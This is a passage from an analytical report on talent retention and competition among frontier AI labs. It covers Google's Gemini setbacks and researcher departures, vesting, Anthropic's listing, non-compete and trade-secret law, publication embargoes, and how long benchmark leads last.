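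Engineers at DeepMind gave Nolan an explanation that has little to do with departures. In the summer of 2025, they said, Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat, and did not make coding a priority. Anthropic and OpenAI did make it a priority, and the skills behind their coding tools proved useful for many other kinds of office work. "By the time you realize something like that", one of the engineers said, several months have passed and you have to catch up.

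The slump then helped cause the departures. Staff told Nolan that people were leaving partly out of frustration at being behind, and some were worn out by 60-hour weeks. Much of the correlation between departures and model quality comes from bad models leading people to resign.

Google had promised in May to release its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June. It missed that date and another in July, and never released the model. It discarded some candidates because they did not improve enough on its smaller Flash models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). In early September, Google's best released model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index.

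Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first only to a small group of security partners. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports Google's claim that Argon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several tests of coding and office work. Bloomberg reported the same day that some Google staff had found the model lacking, but Google said this was inaccurate.

Google opened Argon to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu presented a second model, Carbon, as the company's strongest (*Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) announced its release on 10 November. A cheaper version, Neon, came out on 18 November (*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

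In December 2026 Google is again one of the three companies with the strongest public models, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has not regained the clear lead it had with Gemini 3. Google's published comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

| Date | Staff | Models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | | Gemini 3 takes the lead |
| Early 2026 | Silver leaves | Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February |
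| 18–19 June | Shazeer and Jumper announce they are leaving | Gemini 3.5 Pro is about to miss its first deadline |
| 22 July | | Google says it has begun training Gemini 4 |
| 5 August | Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le leave, and Hassabis steps back | Gemini 3.5 Pro is still unreleased |
| Early September | | Google's best released model is tenth |
| 30 September | | Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon |
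| 10 November | | Google releases Gemini 4 Carbon |

### The lag problem

A model released a few months after a researcher leaves is partly that researcher's work, so Gemini 4 is a poor test of how Google does without its former leaders.

In Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Pichai told investors on 22 July that the main training run for Gemini 4 had started. The call came about five weeks after Shazeer announced his departure and two weeks before Dean and Vinyals left. A lab has to choose a model's design and training data before such a run, usually after months of small experiments, so all three were probably there for most of those decisions. The people who stayed finished the run, trained the model further, tested it and released it.

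If Gemini 4 took 12 months from the first experiments to its unveiling on 30 September, Shazeer was at Google for about 70 per cent of that time, and Dean and Vinyals for about 85 per cent. Time is a crude measure of contribution, but if early decisions matter most, these percentages understate what the three contributed.

If Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals deserve credit for Gemini 4, they also deserve some blame for Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google planned under them and never released. The model missed its June deadline while two of them were still in charge. Losing them can't explain that missed deadline, though it may have made the later delays worse.

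The day after Shazeer announced his move, Ehsan suggested watching whether Google released Gemini models more slowly in the second half of 2026, and called this "the only objective signal" of whether Shazeer's absence mattered. Google then released three versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks. But those releases depended on work that began before he left, so their pace could not have shown much about the effect of his departure.

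A fairer test would be the first generation that Google plans entirely without Shazeer and Dean. Gemini 4 came out about ten and a half months after Gemini 3. If Google started on the next generation the day after Dean left and took as long, the new models would appear in June 2027, but some of their methods might still have come from experiments that Shazeer or Dean had started. The damage may also take more than one product cycle to appear. In the study of scientists who died suddenly, the fall in their coauthors' output took three or four years to become clear.

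Waiting makes it harder to isolate the effect of the departures, because by 2027 Google will have hired more researchers, bought more chips and worked for a year under new management. Cai reports that Kavukcuoglu's promotion pleased senior people in Google's cloud business because they expected him to make Gemini more of a commercial product. If the next generation of Gemini does well, we won't know whether Google could manage without the researchers it lost or whether the new management made up for losing them.

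The lag can also mislead a company about its own position. A lab that has just lost its best researchers may keep topping the rankings for six months with work they left behind, and its executives may conclude that the people who left were not important.

### OpenAI after 2024 and Qwen after 2026

OpenAI's 2024 departures happened long enough ago that the lag is much less of a problem. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, left in May. John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August. In September, chief technology officer Mira Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew, and Barret Zoph, who ran the later stages of training, announced on the same day that they were leaving.

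OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, less than two weeks before that announcement. It presented a much stronger successor, o3, in December and released GPT-5 in August 2025. The early models in this series have the same problem as Gemini 4, since people who had left helped build them or their predecessors. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which was second on the Intelligence Index in November 2026, came out more than two years after Murati's departure, so its quality depends far more on people who stayed or arrived later.

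OpenAI had capable replacements ready. Jakub Pachocki, who took over from Sutskever, had already led the development of GPT-4. The company also grew very fast. At the rate Zeki reports, its research and engineering staff would have almost quadrupled in two years, so a group that made up a tenth of that staff in 2024 would have made up less than 3 per cent by the end.

Some former staff came back, but not always to their old work. Kahn reports that Zoph rejoined OpenAI in early 2026 to lead enterprise sales rather than research. He had left again by June.

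Still, staying near the top is a modest standard for a company that used to lead. In late 2025 Gemini 3 did so well that OpenAI declared an internal "code red", and many insiders thought Anthropic had also pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. By then Schulman had gone to Anthropic, as had Jan Leike, who had helped run OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems. OpenAI survived the departures, but it might have kept its lead for longer if it had kept its people.

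A more recent case is Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, whose Qwen family was among the most widely used open-weight models. Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, resigned in March 2026, and other senior team members left around the same time. Alibaba has continued to release Qwen models, so the project's survival did not depend on Lin.

It's too soon to say more than that about quality, because the first models after March were partly the old team's work. Alibaba did have two advantages. Its shopping and cloud businesses could keep paying for research, and new staff could start from the model weights and long technical reports the Qwen team had published, although competitors could use them too.

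### What helps a company recover

All three companies had many other researchers, a lot of computing power and the money to keep going. Inflection had far fewer resources when Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024, and it stopped competing at the frontier and sold AI to businesses instead. These cases fit the idea that resources help a company recover, but there are only four, and Inflection differed from the others in almost every way. For example, the larger companies lost only a small share of their staff.

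Having other experienced staff probably matters most in the first few months, because someone has to finish the work in progress. Google had Kavukcuoglu, who already oversaw AI design across Alphabet, and was still hiring about two researchers for each one who left. But new recruits can't immediately replace three people who led Gemini. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Cai that Google had "a deep bench of talent" but that losing Dean's group would hurt the company for some time.

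When leading researchers leave, written-down methods are good protection for a company's existing work. Dean and Ghemawat created many of the systems Google still runs on, so much of what they knew is built into software that other engineers can use and maintain without them. Similarly, Google kept AlphaFold and its predictions for more than 200 million proteins after Jumper resigned.

A company's records protect its future work much less than its existing work. According to Axios, the most sought-after researchers offer judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists. A company can keep a record of every experiment Noam Shazeer ran and still not know which one he would have tried next. If he also persuades former colleagues to join him, the loss grows after he leaves.

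Compute lets the remaining researchers try more ideas, so they can be wrong more often and still make progress. Google designs its own AI chips and can pay for very large training runs. These resources may have been especially useful in 2026 because Google knew what it had to fix, and putting more chips and people on a known weakness is much easier than finding the next big idea. In July, Pichai admitted to analysts that Google needed to improve at coding, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*.

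Revenue from other businesses gives a company time to recover. Alphabet took in $109.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, while its flagship model was late, its cloud business grew by 82 per cent. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without being at the frontier. A start-up that spent half a year behind its competitors might lose its customers and be unable to raise more money.

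The income that lets Google survive the loss of its best researchers may also be part of the reason they leave. Kahn suggests that Google may have returned to its usual caution once ChatGPT no longer seemed to threaten it, knowing that its huge number of users would probably protect it. The best researchers don't much like working at a company that is content to keep up.

Google also had its chips, its cash and all three Gemini leaders when it made the wrong bet on coding in 2025, and none of them prevented the slump. Its resources helped it return to the leading group about a year later, and most of the researchers who eventually left were still at Google for much of the recovery.

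## Can pay, law or secrecy keep the advantage inside?

Losing a leading researcher is expensive even for a company as rich as Google, so labs try hard to keep theirs. They rely mainly on pay, because California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, doesn't let employers ban staff from joining a competitor. They can also sue over stolen secrets, publish less, and try to offer reasons to stay that rivals can't match with money.

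### How vesting makes leaving expensive

AI labs pay staff partly in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Employees earn these awards gradually, or "vest" them. On a common four-year schedule, nothing vests until the first anniversary, when a quarter does, and the rest vests monthly after that. Someone who resigns keeps the vested part and loses the rest.

Suppose a researcher joins with shares worth $8 million on that schedule. After three years her lab adds a retention grant, an extra award for staying, worth $4 million and vesting evenly over two more years. This is what she would give up by resigning:

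| Time since joining | First award, share price unchanged | First award, share price tripled | Both awards, share price unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | $8 million | $24 million | $8 million |
| 1 year | $6 million | $18 million | $6 million |
| 2 years | $4 million | $12 million | $4 million |
| 3 years | $2 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| 4 years | Nothing | Nothing | $2 million |

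Without the retention grant, she can leave after four years and lose nothing. The grant delays that date by a year. A rising share price doesn't change the date, but it means she loses much more money if she leaves earlier. A falling price means she loses less.

A rival can still hire her after two years by offering $4 million to replace the shares she would lose, on top of her new pay. Vesting therefore works best against companies that can't afford that. The biggest packages Meta offered in 2025 would have covered almost any such loss.

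The Verge reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 researchers and engineers retention grants, some worth millions of dollars, paid over two years. But competition for recruits can also lead a company to loosen terms that encourage employees to stay. In December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped a rule that new employees must stay six months before any shares vested. That makes joining less risky, but it also means recruits give up less if they leave early.

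Employees who leave a company normally keep their vested shares, whatever they do next. OpenAI once threatened in its exit documents to cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat in May 2024, after Vox reported it.

### Share sales and lock-ups

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so labs sometimes arrange for investors to buy them from staff. In October 2025 OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. A sale like this makes a cash offer from Meta or Google less appealing, but it also gives researchers enough money to retire or start a company.

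A stock-market listing lets staff sell far more of their shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They were priced at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026).

A lock-up agreement usually prevents existing shareholders from selling for some months after a listing. Anthropic let its staff sell some shares at once, which Märkische Oderzeitung's *Anthropic-Börsengang* (2026) describes as rare. Current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The cap on these sales was 10 per cent of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as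 Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

Another 1.3 billion shares, some held by other investors, become available in four batches between 15 December and 2 February. About 1.7 billion more follow after Anthropic publishes its annual results, and the remainder over the rest of the year.

A lock-up applies to former employees as well as current ones, so staff won't necessarily wait until it ends to leave. An Anthropic researcher who resigned the day after the listing kept her vested shares and doesn't have to work there to sell them. Only her unvested shares gave her a financial reason to stay.

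However, a stock market listing can make leaving cheaper for employees with options. At many private companies, people who leave have about 90 days to buy the shares their options cover, and they may owe tax on shares they can't sell. Once the shares are publicly traded and the lock-up allows sales, people who leave can sell some of their shares to pay for the rest.

### Will Anthropic's staff leave now?

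Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Staff held around 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards, according to company filings cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At $83 a share, the options were worth about $144 billion after subtracting the exercise price, and the other awards about $91 billion.

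The total of $235 billion is close to the $232 billion reported in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). Divided among employees, the $235 billion comes to about $44 million each, which is consistent with the average of over $40 million in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026).

Most employees have much less than that. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If so, the median employee held at most a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average.

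On the day of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo asked what the new wealth would do to the company, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Two weeks of trading are too few to judge by, but most employees probably still have a lot to lose by leaving. Zeki puts the growth of the company's research and engineering staff at 152 per cent a year. If the whole company grew that fast, at least 60 per cent of employees joined within the past year, and on the common vesting schedule none of their first award would have vested yet.

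Early employees have the most freedom to leave, and they probably include many of the people who decide which experiments to run. If 50 of Anthropic's 600 richest employees resigned, the company would lose less than 1 per cent of its staff, so its retention rate would hardly change even if those 50 were very hard to replace.

Older evidence from other industries gives Anthropic some reason to worry. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared American companies that listed on the stock market with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. He used swings in the Nasdaq index, which affect whether a company goes ahead, to separate the effect of listing from differences between the companies. After a listing, skilled inventors left, those who stayed became less productive, and the company's own inventions became about 40 per cent less novel, as measured by citations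 in later patents. But listed companies also attracted new inventors and bought more outside technology.

Anthropic's shares also offer recruits less room for growth than they used to. Its valuation rose from about $4 billion to $965 billion in three years, according to 董 in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*. Another 240-fold rise would make it worth about twice the world's annual economic output. OpenAI had not yet listed, so it could still offer shares in a private company.

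If the share price falls, recent recruits will also have less reason to stay. The shares closed at $88.30 on their second day, according to MarketWatch. Shares in the chip company Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after it listed, which hurt employees who had held on to theirs, The Information reports in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. A researcher whose award has halved in value gives up half as much by resigning, and a rival can offer her new shares at today's price.

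### Who kept the gain at Anthropic?

Coff argued that key employees may take most of the gain from their knowledge and leave investors with an ordinary return. Anthropic's filings allow a rough check. Staff could sell 315 million shares on the first day. If that was 10 per cent of their holdings, as the cap suggests, they held about 3.15 billion shares and awards. Cameron puts each of the seven founders' fortunes at more than $20 billion. At the first day's closing price, that is at least 1.4 billion shares in total. MarketWatch counts 13.4 billion existing shares, and the 2.9 billion staff awards bring the total to 16.3 billion.

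| Holder | Shares and awards | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Current and former staff, and directors other than founders | About 3.2 billion | 19% |
| The seven founders | At least 1.4 billion | 9% |
| Outside investors, business partners and others | Up to 11.7 billion | Up to 72% |

Outside shareholders therefore hold most of the company, but people who worked there hold more than a quarter of it, in addition to the salaries they received. The calculation leaves out convertible notes, which can turn into more shares for investors.

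Much of what staff received came from luck rather than hard bargaining. An employee who accepted $200,000 of shares when Anthropic was worth $4 billion would have had about $48 million at the later valuation, before allowing for new shares issued in between. Neither the employee nor the company is likely to have expected that. Early investors had the same luck, so the size of the windfall is weak evidence of which side had more bargaining power.

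The two sides have also been dividing expected profits rather than actual ones. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). About $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge, but the remaining loss was still about $8.3 billion. If large profits never arrive, employees who sell early will have done better than the investors who bought from them.

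Researchers who can afford never to work again will now negotiate from a stronger position, so Coff's argument may fit Anthropic better after the listing than before.

There are fewer figures for OpenAI because it is still private. The Wall Street Journal reported that its share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. The total, about $6 billion, was nearly half the company's revenue that year. The $1.5 million average covers one year, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's $44 million, which is the value of awards built up over several years. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Staff and all other investors shared the remaining 47 per cent, so OpenAI's employees also own less than half of the company.

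### Non-competes and paid notice

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has voided most such clauses since 1872, and since 2024 its law has applied wherever the employee signed them. There is no federal ban. The Federal Trade Commission adopted one in April 2024, but a judge in Texas struck it down that August, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. The rules therefore depend on the state, although the commission can still challenge individual agreements.

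British courts enforce a non-compete if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. The government published options for reform in November 2025, including a limit on length and a complete ban. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had used six-month non-competes for some staff in Britain and year-long ones for some senior researchers, and had paid them during that period. Google said it used such clauses selectively.

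A researcher who is paid to sit out a year still leaves, but her knowledge is a year older by the time a rival can use it. DeepMind has to pay her full salary for no work, and the terms may deter some good candidates from joining. The arrangement also doesn't cover researchers who leave Google's offices in California.

Ronald Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that California's ban on non-competes helped explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology cluster around Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so its engineers tended to stay put, while California's moved freely between companies and took their knowledge with them. Each company would have liked to keep its own staff, but all of them gained from hiring experienced people from one another. The ban preserved that shared benefit by preventing companies from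 using non-competes to protect themselves.

If Gilson is right, the law that helped make California the centre of AI also makes it hard for any single lab there to keep a talent advantage. But he compared two regions that differed in many other ways, including what they made.

Michigan provides a better test because its legislature repealed a decades-old ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, as part of a wider change to competition law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to compare inventors' mobility in Michigan and in states that kept their bans. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8 per cent relative to those states, with the largest falls among inventors who had firm-specific skills and those who worked in narrow technical fields.

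An 8 per cent fall would have only a modest effect on a frontier lab. On SignalFire's figures, it would reduce OpenAI's yearly departures from about 18 per cent of staff to about 16.6 per cent and lengthen the half-life of a group of hires from 3.5 years to 3.8. The effect might be larger for AI researchers because they are narrow specialists, but even twice the effect would add only about nine months to the 3.5-year half-life.

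Labs can't get round the ban by agreeing not to hire from each other. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe were among the technology companies that had such agreements in the 2000s. The Justice Department sued over them in 2010, and those four companies later paid $415 million to settle a claim by their employees.

### What trade-secret law protects

American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A competitor may not steal it or knowingly use a stolen copy, but may discover the same thing independently. An employee who changes jobs may take her general skill and experience with her.

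Memorising a secret doesn't make it hers. In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), the Supreme Court of Ohio held that a client list was still a trade secret when a former employee used it from memory. For an AI researcher, the usual position is roughly this:

| What she knows or has | May she use it at a rival? |
|---|---|
| How to recognise a failing training run | Yes, this is general skill |
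| Methods her old lab has published | Yes, unless a patent covers them |
| An undisclosed recipe for training data that she remembers | No, if it is a trade secret |
| Copies of the old lab's private code | No |
| Which secret experiments failed | Open to dispute |

Knowledge of failed experiments is the hardest to protect. A court can treat knowledge of what doesn't work as a trade secret, because it saves a competitor time and money. But a researcher who obeys the law and says nothing about her old lab can still avoid suggesting an approach she knows won't work. Her old employer would struggle to prove why she never suggested it.

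Some American courts have barred people from taking a new job on the ground that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets. California's courts reject that argument, and the federal trade-secrets law of 2016 doesn't let a judge block a new job merely because of what the person knows.

Lawsuits over departing employees are easiest to win when the employee has copied files. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 files before he left to found a company that Uber bought. Uber settled during the trial for shares worth about $245 million, and the engineer later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret.

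xAI has used the same law against a former engineer, Xuechen Li. In August 2025 it alleged that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI, and a federal judge issued a temporary restraining order against him. Such an order is an emergency measure and doesn't establish that he stole anything.

The following month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that xAI had made allegations about its former employees but had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI. Hiring people who may have taken secrets is not enough to make the new employer liable.

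Apple's suit against OpenAI concerns the hiring company's own behaviour. Apple alleges, according to Axios, that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. If Apple could prove this, it would have the kind of evidence Lin found missing from xAI's complaint. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, but that is evidence only of hiring.

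Trade-secret law can stop a researcher from taking a lab's code and make her careful about what she tells new colleagues, but it can't stop her from using the judgement she developed at the old lab, which is often what the new lab is paying for.

### Does publishing less help?

A lab can also slow the spread of its ideas by publishing less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. According to Nolan, the new rules made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in a product or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research.

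An embargo works against competitors who learn from papers, but it does little against those who hire the people who wrote them, since a researcher who resigns may know the result months before it is published. DeepMind's British non-competes partly solve this problem. If a researcher finishes a paper and then has to wait six months before joining a rival, a six-month embargo on the paper will have expired by the time she starts.

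Secrecy also makes the job less attractive to some scientists. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Scott Stern (2004) studied young biologists who each had several job offers. Among offers made to the same person, those from companies that let their scientists publish paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. Because the comparison is within one person's offers, differences in ability between scientists don't explain the gap. A lab that bans publication may therefore have to pay more to keep the same researcher.

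There is little evidence that the tighter publication rules drove many people away from DeepMind. Publication limits weren't among the main reasons current and former employees gave Nolan for the departures. However, Nolan does report friction with people who had joined to do open-ended research, and researchers at Zeki think the rules may have weakened DeepMind's appeal.

Most of the leavers went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which is also evidence against the idea that publishing rules drove them out. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep important details of how they train their best models secret, so someone who mainly wanted to publish would have had better choices, such as a university. The rules may have mattered more to researchers who left for universities or never applied, but these figures don't include them.

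Labs can also keep secrets from their own staff. According to 董, Dario Amodei said in 2023 that Anthropic tightly restricts its most sensitive information and tries to be open about the rest. He gives staff long talks twice a month and often speaks bluntly on the company's internal chat. A researcher who knows only her own part of a training recipe can't give a rival the rest, but she may do worse work because she doesn't know what her colleagues have tried.

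The listing makes that openness riskier, because employees who know a lot about the business could be accused of insider trading when they sell shares. In July 2026 Anthropic was considering making all staff sell through plans fixed in advance, according to a report by The Information that 董 summarises. Companies usually reserve such plans for executives. One aim was to let information keep circulating freely inside the company, but Anthropic hadn't made a final decision.

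### Mission

Researchers who believe in a company's purpose may turn down better-paid jobs. In the earlier example based on Coff's argument, a researcher was worth $10 million a year to her lab, and matching a rival's bid of up to $9 million left the lab at most $1 million. If she would give up $3 million a year to work on a mission she believes in, her lab can pay her $6 million and keep the other $4 million. Unlike unvested shares, this advantage doesn't expire after four years, and a rival can't easily buy it out.

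Anthropic relies on this more than most labs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's official purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company also planned to give employees a class of stock that lets them vote on certain limited matters but carries no right to money. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community. A purpose like this also depends on trust in the company's leaders. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business.

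Anthropic's low turnover fits the idea that its mission keeps people, but its staff also became rich over the same years. While the company's value was rising so quickly, even someone who only wanted the money had good reason to stay. All seven founders stayed too, but each had billions of dollars at stake.

Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic now asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Its chief executive reportedly worries about recruits drawn by money. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy about it. But the question is a weak filter, because other candidates can guess what the company would like to hear and the job can make them multimillionaires. Some reportedly spend more than $4,000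 on private coaching to get hired.

A mission can also make people leave, as it did when Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, and on the day of Anthropic's listing he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision.

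People who joined for the shares might have ignored Coxon's concerns, while those who joined to make AI safer are the most likely to resign if they think the company has stopped trying. Anthropic can therefore keep them only if it continues to convince them that it is still trying, and it now has to do so while answering to public shareholders. The listing will also make the mission's effect on retention easier to measure, because over the next few years many early employees will sell enough shares never to need a salary again, and more of those who stay will be there for the work, the colleagues or the cause.

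## How long does a technical lead last?

A lab can lose its lead even if it keeps all its researchers, because rivals can copy its methods or develop their own. Public rankings of AI models now make it possible to measure how long a lead lasts. For older industries, the best-known evidence is a survey from the 1980s.

### How fast industrial secrets leaked

For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, the economist Edwin Mansfield (1985) collected data from 100 American firms on how soon rivals learned about their new products and processes. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop one within 12 to 18 months. Once it existed, they knew in detail how it worked within about a year. Rivals would therefore typically have heard of a three-year project by the time it was half finished.

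Information reached rivals through different channels in different industries. In some, engineers took it with them when they changed jobs, or exchanged it at conferences and in private conversation. In others, firms learned more from shared suppliers and customers, from patent applications, or by taking a rival's product apart.

Mansfield measured how long information about a new product took to reach rivals, but a firm that knows how a product works may still need years to make its own. Analysts of AI usually measure the time until a rival releases a model that scores as well as the leader's, which comes later. If the gap between the two models is six months, either the rival learned the leader's method in less than six months or it matched the leader's scores another way.

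### How long GPT-4 and o1 stayed ahead

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and stayed ahead for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took longer to catch up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from each period on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. In December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, just below the 95.5 of GPT-4o, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that was not much more capable.

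GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which caught up with it, about 19 months after that training ended. But Claude 3 Opus must also have existed for a while before its release, so only the difference between the two delays should be added to the gap between the release dates.

OpenAI's next big advance was o1-preview, a reasoning model it released in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind at its release, exactly the time since o1-preview came out. But R1 was still 12.1 points short on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. So o1's lead over open-weight models lasted either four months or more than eight, depending on the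 tests.

Either figure is much shorter than GPT-4's lead. GPT-4 depended on an enormous training run, and rivals needed time to find the money and chips for one. Reasoning depended more on an idea, which labs could apply to models they already had, and by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing related research. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several labs followed o1 within months, some with several times less training compute.

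Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each new era. They start the latest era, AI agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed 4.8 months later. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and an open-weight model took six months to pass it. That is more than half of the previous era's eight and a half months, and three eras aren't many to draw a trend from.

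### How far behind open-weight models are now

Raschka measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

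A lag measured like this grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160. OpenAI had scored 157 with a model released in March and 162 with one from April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. By then the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had not yet been released.

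Britain's AI Security Institute found a slightly smaller gap in the summer. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

By most measures of general ability, a technical lead lasts three to five months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

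### Gaps between the leading closed labs

The top labs are much closer to each other. To compare them, Epoch AI combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It assumes that a model's result on a test depends on the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D, and a slope s for how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

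A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare models that took different tests.

Mantell and Stewart report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and Google released Argon to the public on 13 October, so Google was at least six weeks behind Anthropic.

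Anthropic then took the lead alone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November. By 26 November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported both companies at 174, apparently on the same index. If so, Anthropic held the record alone for at most 17 days.

According to the research group Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, the record has passed from one lab to another 12 times since GPT-4. The 13 leads over roughly 45 months therefore lasted about three and a half months each on average. People who use the models may hardly notice which lab is ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of each other on the voting site Arena in March. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time.

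### Why the measured lags may be too short

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and analysts using different tests disagreed widely about how far behind it was. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) calculated three of the lags below in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, using a preliminary score for the ECI figures.

| Measure | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Tests chosen by Cloutier and colleagues | None, as it may score higher than Claude Fable 5 |
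| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
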